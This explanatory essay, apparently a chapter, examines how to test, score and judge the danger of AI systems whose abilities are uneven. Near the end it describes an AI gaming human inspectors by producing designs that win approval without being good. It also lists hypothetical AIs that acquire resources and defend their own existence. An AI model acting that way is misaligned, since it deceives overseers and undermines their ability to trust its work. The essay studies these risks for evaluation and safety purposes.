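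However, the choice of unit affects only which profile looks uneven, not whether the two differ. The invented System A's best score was 25 times its worst when the human was the unit, and the human's best score was likewise 25 times the worst when A was the unit.

A poor human baseline can still exaggerate or hide the difference. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), claims about the human level depend on the benchmark and on the people who took it, and many studies use samples that are small or chosen for convenience. In the Gemini example, the human mathematics scores came from experts. Ordinary adults would do much worse in such a competition, so comparing the models with them would raise both models' mathematics scores and make their profiles more uneven.

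Some unevenness is visible without comparing machines to people. Tsiokos judged his networks against exact answers, and they were right almost everywhere but wrong on particular boards and sequences. A chatbot that solves a problem and then fails when someone rewords it is unreliable, however well people do on the same problem. Developers might be able to fix this kind of failure, but choosing a different human sample would not remove it.

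Some of the unevenness is probably also fundamental. A system with limited time and memory has to rely on assumptions that suit some tasks better than others, so it can't be equally good at everything. But theory doesn't determine how large the differences must be or which abilities will lag. Weaknesses that come from tokens, fixed weights or a lack of checkable answers depend on how people currently build these systems, and a different design could have different weaknesses.

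## How to test and score a system with an unfamiliar profile

When a person shows one ability, we often infer others. A woman who solves hard logic puzzles can almost certainly remember what she did yesterday, but a language model that solves the same puzzles may remember nothing about yesterday. The model's strengths and weaknesses depend on how developers built and trained it, so a tester has to find out which of the usual inferences still hold.

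### What an IQ score shows

Vets can estimate a horse's age from its teeth because people have compared the teeth of many horses whose ages they knew. The same method would give a meaningless number for a shark, because sharks replace their teeth throughout their lives. IQ tests depend on similar comparisons, and psychologists trust them because people who do well on the puzzles tend to do well at other things too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can already beat the human average on such tests. They deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence, because at best the puzzles correlate with a broader ability in humans.

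Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain the problem using the theory that psychologists use to check their own tests. In its simplest form, a person's score on one question is

starting level + (link × ability) + chance

The starting level reflects how easy the question is, and the link is how strongly the score depends on the ability. Psychologists estimate both from a sample of a particular population. Before they compare two groups, they should check for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic problem about cricket lacks it if half the class has never seen cricket, because those children will be less likely to solve it than classmates who are equally good at arithmetic. A language model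 that met the puzzles in its training data has a similar advantage over a person who reasons equally well.

Personality questionnaires provide some of the clearest evidence that human tests can work differently on machines. They typically ask both whether you are talkative and whether you are quiet, and reverse the scoring of the second question. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 language models. People who agreed with one kind of statement tended to disagree with its opposite (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), while models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other (+0.61 to +0.81). Response bias, a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

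A model that gives the highest answer to every question can still score much like a person. Sühr and colleagues mention a sample of people whose average scores on five personality traits were between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose a model answers 5 to every question, and half the questions are reverse-scored, so that a 5 counts as a 1. The model's average is then 3, which is within the human range even though its answers didn't depend on what the questions asked.

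Ability tests are harder to game, because a model can't solve difficult puzzles by giving the same answer every time. A high score means the model solved the puzzles or remembered their solutions. It may also predict other scores, since models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. But researchers found that pattern by comparing models with each other, so it doesn't show that a model that did better than 90% of people on a test would do better than 90% of people at work.

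Strict measurement invariance may be too demanding. According to *GYROval*, some researchers consider it too restrictive, and an index of human values fails the check across countries and cultures. A test that fails this check can still be useful if its scores predict what we want to know. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) calls this ecological validity, meaning that results carry over to real-world settings. A researcher could check an IQ test's ecological validity for machines by giving it to many models and seeing whether their scores predict success at jobs they haven't practised. Sühr and colleagues cite a study in which Jung and colleagues ran a similar check on human questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. The models' scores did not match their behaviour on related tasks well enough for the questionnaires to count as valid.

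### Adversarial images

A bizarre failure is as hard to interpret as an impressive success. An adversarial image is a picture changed so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, mislabels it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe how sceptics use these errors. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a row of painted facades that looks like a real village from the front. Marcus called deep learning superficial and argued that people were wrong to say such systems had learned concepts.

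Andrew Ilyas and colleagues interpreted the errors differently in their 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, altered it slightly until a classifier identified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, so most of the labels looked wrong to a person. A new classifier trained on these pictures did much better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It could have learned what cats look like only from the faint patterns that the alterations had added, so the same patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats, where people don't notice them.

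Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that the classifiers are responding reasonably, by a process alien to us. This fits their view that one bizarre error shows little about general intelligence. The psychologist Chaz Firestone gave another reason for caution in a 2020 article, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is what a system knows or can do, while performance is what it does on a particular occasion, with the eyesight, time and instructions it has. A human eye can't register the tiny changes in an adversarial image, but a classifier receives the exact value of every pixel, so the test compares eyesight as well as understanding. Firestone recommended putting people and machines under similar limits before drawing conclusions about competence.

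Sceptics can reply that a pattern may be real and still be the wrong thing to rely on. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. Water does predict boats, and the classifier's errors will be consistent, but it will miss a boat in a car park and report one in an empty harbour. We wouldn't say it had learned what a boat is. Ilyas and colleagues showed that their classifiers used patterns that hold across one collection of photographs. They didn't show that these patterns have anything to do with what the photographed objects are, so their result is compatible with shallow learning.

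To find out which reading is right in a given case, a tester can change the incidental features and keep the object the same. A system that understands boats should recognise one in a car park. The tester can also remove the suspected limit. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word until it spells the word out could count all along. An error that persists through every fair change of format is much better evidence of missing competence.

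Developers can also learn about a system's errors by retraining it. If they correct a few errors and the system then avoids others of the same kind, it probably needed only a small adjustment. If it improves only on the corrected examples, it has memorised exceptions.

The same checks apply to successes. McCoy and colleagues, cited by Sühr and colleagues, found that language models do better when the correct answer is common text. A model that can reverse the letters of any word shouldn't need the result to be familiar. People also stumble more over unfamiliar words, so a small drop in accuracy on uncommon answers would prove little. But a model that rarely succeeds unless the answer is common has probably not learned the procedure, however high its average score.

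### When one weakness should sink the total

Most reports combine many results into one number, and a careless method can introduce weights that nobody chose. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose one model gets 90% in law and 50% in chemistry, and another gets the reverse. If we average over all these questions, the first model gets 84% and the second 56%. Law counts almost six times as much as chemistry because the test has more questions about it.

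Even equal weights allow a strength to hide a weakness. Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, published in October 2025, calls this compensability and proposes a family of averages that permit less and less of it. For ten scores, the formula is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

When p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the more the weakest scores count, and as p approaches −∞ only the lowest score matters. Fourati doesn't think any single value of p is right, so he averages M(p) over all values from −1 to 1. The result is an area under a curve, expressed as a percentage.

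He applied the method to GPT-5's scores in the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. The scores range from 100 in mathematics to 0 in long-term memory storage.

| Way of combining GPT-5's scores | Published | Recalculated with a true zero |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 58 | 57 |
| p = 0.5 | 50 | 49 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 16 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
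| Area score | 24 | 22 |

(The published figures start from the earlier total of 58%.)

The geometric mean should be zero, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. The published figure is 16 because Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a floor of 0.000001, which he suggests treating as the smallest competence a test could detect. But the choice of floor largely determines the result. His formula uses scores out of 100, and with that floor it would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 10. The published 16 fits a calculation with scores out of 1. If the floor were one point out of 100, the geometric mean would be 39. The area score depends much less on the floor, and changes by only about two points if we restore the true zero.

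The geometric mean also gives too much credit for the first small gain in an ability that scored zero. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 1, its ordinary average would hardly change, but its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 39. Another 29 points of memory would raise the geometric mean by only about 16 more. Yet a model that can remember one grocery list in a hundred is nearly as forgetful as one that can remember none.

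As evidence for the area score, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the ARC series, where one version of the model scored about 18% and another about 10%. This is weak support, because a percentage on a test depends on how hard its makers chose to make the questions, so there is no reason to expect it to match a percentage of human ability.

Test difficulty also causes problems within the measure. Fourati applied it to 17 published benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58 against 57, but a lower harmonic mean, 11 against 17. Two benchmarks account for most of the reversal. One tests whether a model can find things on a screen, and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 to Claude's 36.2, which is a real weakness. The other consists of very hard competition mathematics, and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0 to Claude's 1.6. Both models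 failed almost completely at problems most people couldn't solve either, but the 0.6-point difference has a large effect on the harmonic mean.

Strict averages, such as the geometric mean, penalise weaknesses more heavily when abilities are divided more finely. GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech and zero for rhythm and musical judgement. Its overall hearing score is 60% with Hendrycks and colleagues' weights, but almost zero with a geometric mean of the separate skills. Fourati takes this as a sign that the original scores are inflated. But the same rule would give a tone-deaf professor a hearing score near zero, and a strict average of her scores across the ten domains would then make her total very low.

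A single low score should sharply reduce the total when a job needs every ability and nothing can substitute for the weak one. Suppose a machine reads a patient's notes correctly 90% of the time, chooses a suitable drug 90% of the time and remembers the patient's allergies 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole prescription right about 8% of the time, although its average score is 63%. If the hospital's software displays the allergies on every prescription, the machine no longer needs to remember them, and its success rate rises to 81%. For an agency that gives the machine only separate, unrelated tasks, the plain average might be good enough. The right way to combine the scores therefore depends on the work, and evaluators can't work it out from the machine's profile alone.

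### Scoring by what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question by how much of each ability it requires, and each machine by how much of each ability it has. *Nature* published the study in 2026.

One method rates the demands of each test question on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. For example, a standard psychological puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

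The last two scales separate ability from things that distort test scores. A model may answer a common question from memory, which makes it look more capable than it is. A long question makes it look less capable, because small chances of error add up even if each step is easy. Zhou and colleagues also recorded the chance that a guess would fail, which is 75% for a question with four choices.

They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. A sample of its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on. They then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for instance, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge, and plotted how the model's success fell as that demand rose. They defined the model's ability as the level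 of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, this was 4.3.

The ability score depends much less on the choice of questions than a percentage does. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If the testers had included 500 copies of each question at level 5, its percentage would have fallen below 40, but its ability score would still have been 4.3. The score also doesn't depend on which people or other models took the test. A human percentile changes with the sample of people, and factor analysis can give different results whenever researchers add models.

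The scales also explain individual failures. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. We can predict that the system will fail because its second ability is too low. Its low first ability doesn't matter because the question doesn't require it. With this approach, we don't have to decide whether one weakness should make the total score low, because a weakness counts only against tasks that need that ability.

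To test the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each model that used a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect program would score 1. They compared these programs with two alternatives that used the wording of the questions.

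| Questions the program had to predict | Demand ratings | Word statistics | Specially trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the specially trained language model did as well as the program that used the ratings, but it took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the program took four seconds. The ratings helped most on unfamiliar material, which matters most to someone deciding whether to use a system for a new job. A benchmark's average score doesn't help predict which individual questions a system will get right, because it implies the same chance of success on every question.

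Still, 0.75 is far from reliable, and the predictions worsened most for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a shortage of very hard questions, and they plan to extend the scales beyond level 5. The shortage must be more serious for the much stronger models of 2026. The questions were also all text. Few tested social understanding, and none involved finding a way through a building.

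The method also depends on human judgment. Zhou and colleagues dropped working memory and processing speed as uninformative about machines, but they wrote the scales in terms that people understand and defined a question's length by the time a competent person needs to answer it. All 18 scales could miss a difficulty that only machines have. Counting the letters in a word, for example, would probably get a low rating on every scale, even if a model that reads text in chunks does it badly. The scales are probably the best existing way to relate an unfamiliar profile to particular tasks, but testers still have to look for failures that no human rater would expect.

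### Abilities that people lack

Comparing a system with humans fails when people can't do the task at all. Burnell and colleagues give the examples of sensing with lidar and generating images directly. Suppose one machine's lidar can detect a cable at 10 metres and another's at 200. Both machines outperform all unaided people, so their percentiles are identical, even though only the second could safely fly a helicopter.

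We need to measure such abilities in physical units such as metres, by error rates, or by comparison with people who have the right instruments. We could also test whether the system achieves the purpose the ability serves. If a person and a machine both have to cross a dark warehouse without hitting anything, it doesn't matter that one uses a torch and the other a laser. Demand scales could also measure these abilities if someone wrote levels for detecting objects at various distances.

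Some abilities have only a partial human counterpart. People read text by sight or touch, whereas a language model receives it without having to make out the letters. Burnell and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of perception, and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. This standard is sensible for comparing how well people and machines understand a text, but it wouldn't measure what a machine gains by taking in a thousand pages at once.

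None of these methods finds abilities that nobody has thought of. Legg and Hutter's universal measure would include them, but nobody can calculate it. Testers can instead give a system open-ended goals, watch for successes they can't explain, and write tests for the abilities that produced them.

### Tools and harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The context features determine which parts of a growing record the model keeps in view as it works.

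Changing the software around the model therefore raised its score by 37 points. The most likely explanation is that the model could work out the unfamiliar environments but often lost track of what it had already learned, and that the second harness prevented this. If so, the lower score partly reflected a limit on performance, in Firestone's sense, and the model had more competence than it showed. But keeping track of things is part of how people solve such puzzles, and in the second test the software did some of this for the model.

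Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They argue that outsiders often can't separate the model from the system's other components, and that testing the bare model wouldn't show how the product performs in use. They also point out that we don't test the brain's specialised parts one by one before calling a person intelligent. They admit that their approach awkwardly makes a model seem more intelligent whenever someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

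Whether a tool should count depends on what we want to find out. An employer who will use the model with its harness should look at the score with the harness. Someone comparing two companies' models needs the same harness for both, which makes 62.7% the fairer figure. Someone testing memory for historical events has to switch off internet access because, as Burnell and colleagues note, the test would otherwise measure only the ability to search.

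A claim about general intelligence needs more care, because a harness can contain its designers' solution to the test. Chollet raised the same problem about chess programs. A simple precaution is to freeze the harness before testing it on tasks that its designers have never seen, preferably of a different kind. If OpenAI's features also helped Astra with a month of bookkeeping, they would be a general form of memory, and it would be natural to count them as part of the system. If they helped only with puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, the 99.9% would be little evidence of ability at anything else.

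The people in the comparison should have the same help as the machine, as Burnell and colleagues' protocol requires. If the machine's software keeps an organised record of every move, a person with a notebook is a fairer comparison than one who has to remember everything.

### What a report should contain

Readers can't properly judge the claim that a system is "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" without knowing which humans and tasks it covers, and what access and effort each side had. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends reporting these details, along with who wrote the standard, who gains if a system meets it, who checks the result and who can revise the standard. A company with a financial interest in the result may still be right, but readers should know about that interest.

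A report also has to state how uncertain its figures are. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so a rival with 75 may be no better. Burnell and colleagues note that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task, especially a long one. A set of questions that is poor or tests the wrong ability can mislead even when the statistical margin is small. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends checking whether results hold when the wording, tools or model version changes, and treats any profile as provisional and specific to the test conditions.

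Here is what a short report might contain for an invented system that handles insurance claims.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, date, instructions, search tool and memory file |
| Tasks | 300 routine claims and 100 disputed ones, all private |
| Human comparison | 60 claims handlers with the same files, tools and time limit |
| Routine claims | System 91% (margin 3 points), people 94% |
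| Disputed claims | System 48% (margin 10 points), people 82% |
| Effect of tools | Without search, 21% on disputed claims |
| Known failures | Misses contradictions between two documents, even after rewording |
| Cost | Four minutes and 60 cents per claim, against 35 minutes of staff time |
| Independence | An outside laboratory wrote and ran the test, and the developer paid |

If the report gave only the 80% total, readers might conclude that the system was fairly good at insurance claims. The separate figures show that it is nearly as good as the staff at routine claims but much worse at disputed ones. They also show that it relies heavily on its search tool, so the insurer should find out what happens when the tool is unavailable.

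A full report would also list the demands of each group of claims, so that another company could judge whether its own claims are similar. Burnell and colleagues warn that even thorough ability tests can't replace a trial of the system on the job. The tests can help explain why a trial went badly, but the insurer would still need to run a trial on its own claims before relying on the system.

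## Foreseeing failures and judging danger when abilities are uneven

Most people who use an AI system never test it carefully. They ask it a few questions and use the answers to decide what other tasks to give it. This works much better for judging a new colleague than for judging an AI system.

### Consultants with GPT-4

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether professionals can tell what a model is good at, an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to the summary in Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts.

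On 18 tasks that involved inventing and marketing a product, consultants with access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality than those without it. But access to GPT-4 lowered accuracy on a business case that required consultants to combine a spreadsheet with interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 60.0% in one of the AI groups and 70.6% in the other.

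Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, explains in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* that they chose the business case so that GPT-4 would give a wrong but convincing answer, and that such a task was hard to find. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks in their normal work. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers found that the boundary of GPT-4's abilities wasn't obvious even to highly skilled workers, so experience offers limited protection when they do meet one. A current model might well solve that case, but the experiment gives no reason to think that people would find the new boundary easier to see.

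### Guessing from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form these expectations. Respondents in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects from mathematics to law.

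For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change how people expected it to do on the other. Someone who sees a model solve a university physics problem will probably trust it with elementary arithmetic, but won't conclude anything about its knowledge of Japanese literature. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that were likely to change people's expectations, and concentrated the survey on those. The small model could predict many of the changes from the wording of the questions, so people seem to generalise in consistent ways.

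The researchers then tested whether models met these expectations. Larger models served people better when mistakes had minor consequences, but the largest models did worse when mistakes had serious ones, because people who had seen only a short exchange became too confident in them.

An example from the paper, with invented numbers, shows how a better model can leave its user worse off. Suppose a user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. The first model can do only arithmetic. The user notices this, gives it only the arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers. The second model can also do multivariable calculus, which is normally the harder kind, but it can't do single-variable calculus. The user sees it solve some hard problems and gives it all 300 questions, so it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer earns one point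 and a wrong one loses nothing, the second model scores 200 and the first scores 100. If each wrong answer loses two points, the second model scores zero and the first still scores 100.

The survey used exam questions and a hypothetical model, and respondents saw only one answer before they revised each estimate. Someone who uses the same model every day would probably learn more about it. But first impressions matter when a company is choosing software, and they rest on a natural assumption. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) suggests that people expect others to represent the world as they do, because until recently nobody had met a non-human that could answer questions fairly reliably.

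The same assumption also fails for long tasks in more recent data. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (revised August 2026) compares how success falls as tasks get longer. It divides the length of task that a worker completes 80% of the time by the length the worker completes half the time, so a lower ratio means that success falls more gradually. The ratio would be about 0.32 for a machine that is equally likely to fail in every minute of work. It is about 0.2 for language models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. The table applies the paper's curves to three workers who each complete half of their 90-minute tasks.

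| Worker | Chance of completing a 16-hour task |
|---|---|
| Person | 20% |
| Recent language model | 3% |
| Machine with a constant risk of failure | 0.06% |

A manager who knew only that a person and a model did equally well on 90-minute jobs would be badly wrong to expect equal results on a two-day job. Models have become able to do far longer tasks since GPT-4, but the ratio has hardly changed. (The figures for very long tasks depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.)

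Software may be better than people at predicting these failures. Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings predict which questions a model will get wrong, even on new benchmarks, but the researchers compared their method only with other programs, not with human forecasters. Asking the model itself is less promising, since *Cognitive Dark Matter* cites several studies in which models consistently overestimated their own abilities.

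### Gans's bridge

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) describes the user's problem mathematically. He assumes that an AI system's reliability varies from task to task and that users know only how reliable it is on average.

He places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer drifts at random from one task to the next, so answers to distant tasks tend to differ more. The AI system knows the correct answer at certain scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Its expected squared error on a task is

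(distance to the known point on the left × distance to the known point on the right) ÷ length of the gap

In a gap of length 8, the error is (4 × 4) ÷ 8 = 2 in the middle, but only (1 × 7) ÷ 8 = 0.875 at a distance of 1 from either end. In a gap of length 2, it never exceeds 0.5.

Gans compares the known points to the supports of a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone who walks across spends 80% of the journey on the long spans, so the average length of the span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Similarly, if a user's tasks are spread evenly along the line, most of them will fall in the large gaps in the system's knowledge, while a benchmark that tests every gap equally will make the system look better than it is.

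Suppose a user gains 1 − error ÷ q from relying on the system for a task, where q is the error at which she breaks even, in her case 1. The average error within a gap is a sixth of its length, so the benchmark implies an average error of 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 and a gain of 0.17 per task. On her actual tasks, the average error is 6.8 ÷ 6 = 1.13, and she loses 0.13 per task.

She would do much better if she could see the likely error on each task before deciding whether to use the system. She would then use it for every task in the short spans and for tasks within about 1.2 metres of a support in the long ones. These make up 43% of her tasks, and her average gain across all her tasks would be 0.24.

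More training, in Gans's model, adds known points. If there are twice as many, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres.

| Spans | Gain per task if she always relies on the system | Gain per task if she can see the likely error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 metres | −0.13 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 4 metres | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Gans points out that the user still spends 80% of her time on the longer spans, so the system is as uneven as before in relative terms. He thinks this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve. But in this example the failures no longer hurt her, because no task has an error above 1. If she responded to the better system by giving it riskier work, with a tolerance of 0.5 instead of 1, she would again lose 0.13 per task.

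Where developers add knowledge also matters. Adding a support in the middle of each 8-metre span would reduce the average length under the walker from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while adding one in the middle of each 2-metre span would reduce it only to 6.6. The plain average span would be 3.3 metres either way, so a developer who cared only about the benchmark would have no reason to fix the worst gap first.

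Users rarely get a reliable estimate of the error on each task, so they have to learn from experience where a system works. Gans shows that this can be quick for a narrow job with standard forms and slow for open-ended work. Users can also stop learning because they stop asking, which Gans calls an abstention trap. An accountant who got bad answers about tax in 2024 may never ask a model about tax again, and so won't find out that newer models can answer. Gans assumes that new versions never get worse at anything, but further training can damage old skills. If that happens, the accountant may also keep relying on a model for work it no longer does well.

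Gans's model doesn't use data from real AI systems, and it assumes that gaps in an AI's abilities are random. Some real weaknesses have known causes, such as the way software divides words into tokens. A user who understands that cause can expect trouble with any question about spelling without testing each one, so she will face fewer surprises than the model implies.

### Would human-like failures be easier to foresee?

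*Cognitive Dark Matter* proposes to make machines fail in more familiar ways. The researchers asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, which a beginner might find difficult to write. But they often set up illegal positions, such as one with Black already in check on White's turn. The paper calls this mistake "not merely wrong; it's alien". A beginner would at least have checked that the page offered real endgames.

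It attributes such mistakes to mental processes that people rarely describe in the text models learn from. For example, people solving a problem notice when a method isn't working and try another, but they seldom write this down. The researchers would therefore train models on what people say when they think aloud, on their eye movements and brain activity, and on psychological models of how they decide. They suggest about 500 hours of recordings as a first test. They expect systems trained this way to fail "in ways we can understand, anticipate, and correct".

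This is plausible, because people have a lifetime of practice anticipating human mistakes. We expect a tired colleague to skip a check, and we know which parts of a job a trainee will find hard. But nobody has shown that the proposed training would produce these processes, which the researchers describe as an open empirical question, or that users would then foresee more failures.

Familiar behaviour can also make people less careful, so a machine that behaves like a person nine times out of ten might be more dangerous the tenth time than one that always seems strange. GPT-4 harmed the consultants' work because its wrong answer looked like a good consultant's. Harvard Business School, discussing the experiment, warned that polished output doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

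For example, suppose a strange system makes mistakes in 10% of its reports, and the staff check every report and catch nine mistakes in ten. Then 1% of the reports go out with a mistake. A more human-like system makes mistakes in only 3%, but the staff trust it and stop checking, so 3% go out with a mistake. To find out whether human-like processes help, researchers would have to measure both how many mistakes a system makes and how many its users miss.

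A machine's failures can also be predictable even if it doesn't resemble people. A diver can rely on a depth gauge, which is nothing like a human sense, because she knows its range and accuracy. An AI system that reliably estimated its own error on each task would help Gans's user, however strange its methods. Human-like processes are one way to make a system predictable, but it isn't yet clear that they are the best.

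### Dangerous below the human level

Besides failing in ways users don't expect, a system can be dangerous because it succeeds, and an uneven profile makes this second danger easy to overlook. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including the Pandemic AI and Cyberwarfare AI mentioned earlier. The weaknesses in the table's last column are illustrative and don't come from their paper.

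| Type | What it can do | What it might be bad at |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Understanding a joke |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out attacks in several stages on critical infrastructure | Recognising a tune |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence | Calculus |
| Recursive AI | Do all the research needed to build much more advanced AI, without human help | Reading a face |

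None of these weaknesses would make the system safe, because the dangerous work doesn't require the abilities it lacks. Even when the work does require a missing ability, the weakness may offer little protection if someone else can make up for it. A system that can find flaws in software but can't talk convincingly on the telephone could work with a criminal who can. The danger then depends on what the two can do together. Schneider's savant systems, which have extreme abilities and serious deficits, could be especially useful in such partnerships.

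A system with roughly the strengths and weaknesses of today's language models could therefore become extremely powerful in some domains while remaining far below human level in others. Anyone who asks only when AGI will arrive could miss this. It would be more useful to ask what abilities future systems are likely to have, what tasks those abilities make possible, and what people or the systems themselves could do as a result.

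Weaknesses sometimes limit danger. A system that forgets everything between sessions would struggle to run a secret operation for months, unless it could keep notes. A system that can't work in a laboratory needs someone else to produce any pathogen it designs. But safety plans that rely on such limits have to be revised when the limits disappear, and some large gaps in ability have closed within months.

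Unreliability also protects people less than it seems to. An employer needs a system that gets nearly every task right, whereas an attacker may need only one success. Suppose a system succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a computer. It would be far too unreliable to use as an employee, but if it can make 50 independent attempts without getting caught, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation doesn't apply where each attempt takes a lot of money or effort, or where a failure alerts the defenders, but many attacks on software are easy and cheap to repeat.

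### A separate threshold for each danger

An overall score is a poor guide to dangers of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score is capped, so superhuman mathematics adds nothing to it, and hacking isn't one of its ten domains. A model could therefore become far more dangerous while its score stayed the same. It could also gain 10 points for long-term memory without becoming able to do any particular harm.

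Because a model's abilities can be uneven, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic assess different dangers separately. A model might cross the threshold for cyberattacks, which would call for tighter security and limits on who can use it, without coming close to the one for biological weapons. Separate thresholds mean developers don't have to weigh one ability against another, since being weak in biology doesn't make a model's hacking skills less dangerous.

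Thresholds don't avoid every problem with scores. Someone still has to decide which dangers deserve a threshold, and a new danger may not be on the list. Two moderate abilities can also be dangerous together. A model that is below the threshold for hacking and not especially persuasive might still write messages that trick employees into revealing their passwords, and then use those passwords effectively.

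Failing a test is weak evidence that a model can't do the task. If a model fails all of 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Better instructions or tools might raise the rate further. Testers checking whether a model is dangerous should therefore give it the help that a determined attacker would have.

Safety testers could also fall into Gans's abstention trap. If they decide that a model is too weak at chemistry to be worth testing, and assume the same of later versions, they may find out after everyone else that it has improved. Each new version needs new tests in the domains where failure once seemed certain.

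### Leaving abilities out on purpose

If some dangers depend on particular abilities, developers might make a system safer by leaving those abilities out. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant recommend more work on powerful systems that don't model people. Such a system might excel at engineering with almost no knowledge of human psychology.

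Their main argument is about checking a system's work. Suppose we ask an AI system to design a city's transport network, and the design looks good to us. If the system knows about transport but not about people, it has no way to aim at our approval, so a design that looks good probably is good. If it has a detailed model of what people approve of, it may have found a bad design that we like. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

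To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half the designs a system might produce are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones. If the system doesn't model people, the inspectors also approve 10% of the bad ones, so 90% of the approved designs are good. If the system has learned what impresses inspectors, they may approve 60% of the bad ones, and then only 60% of the approved designs are good. The inspectors are equally careful in both cases, but in the second their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good.

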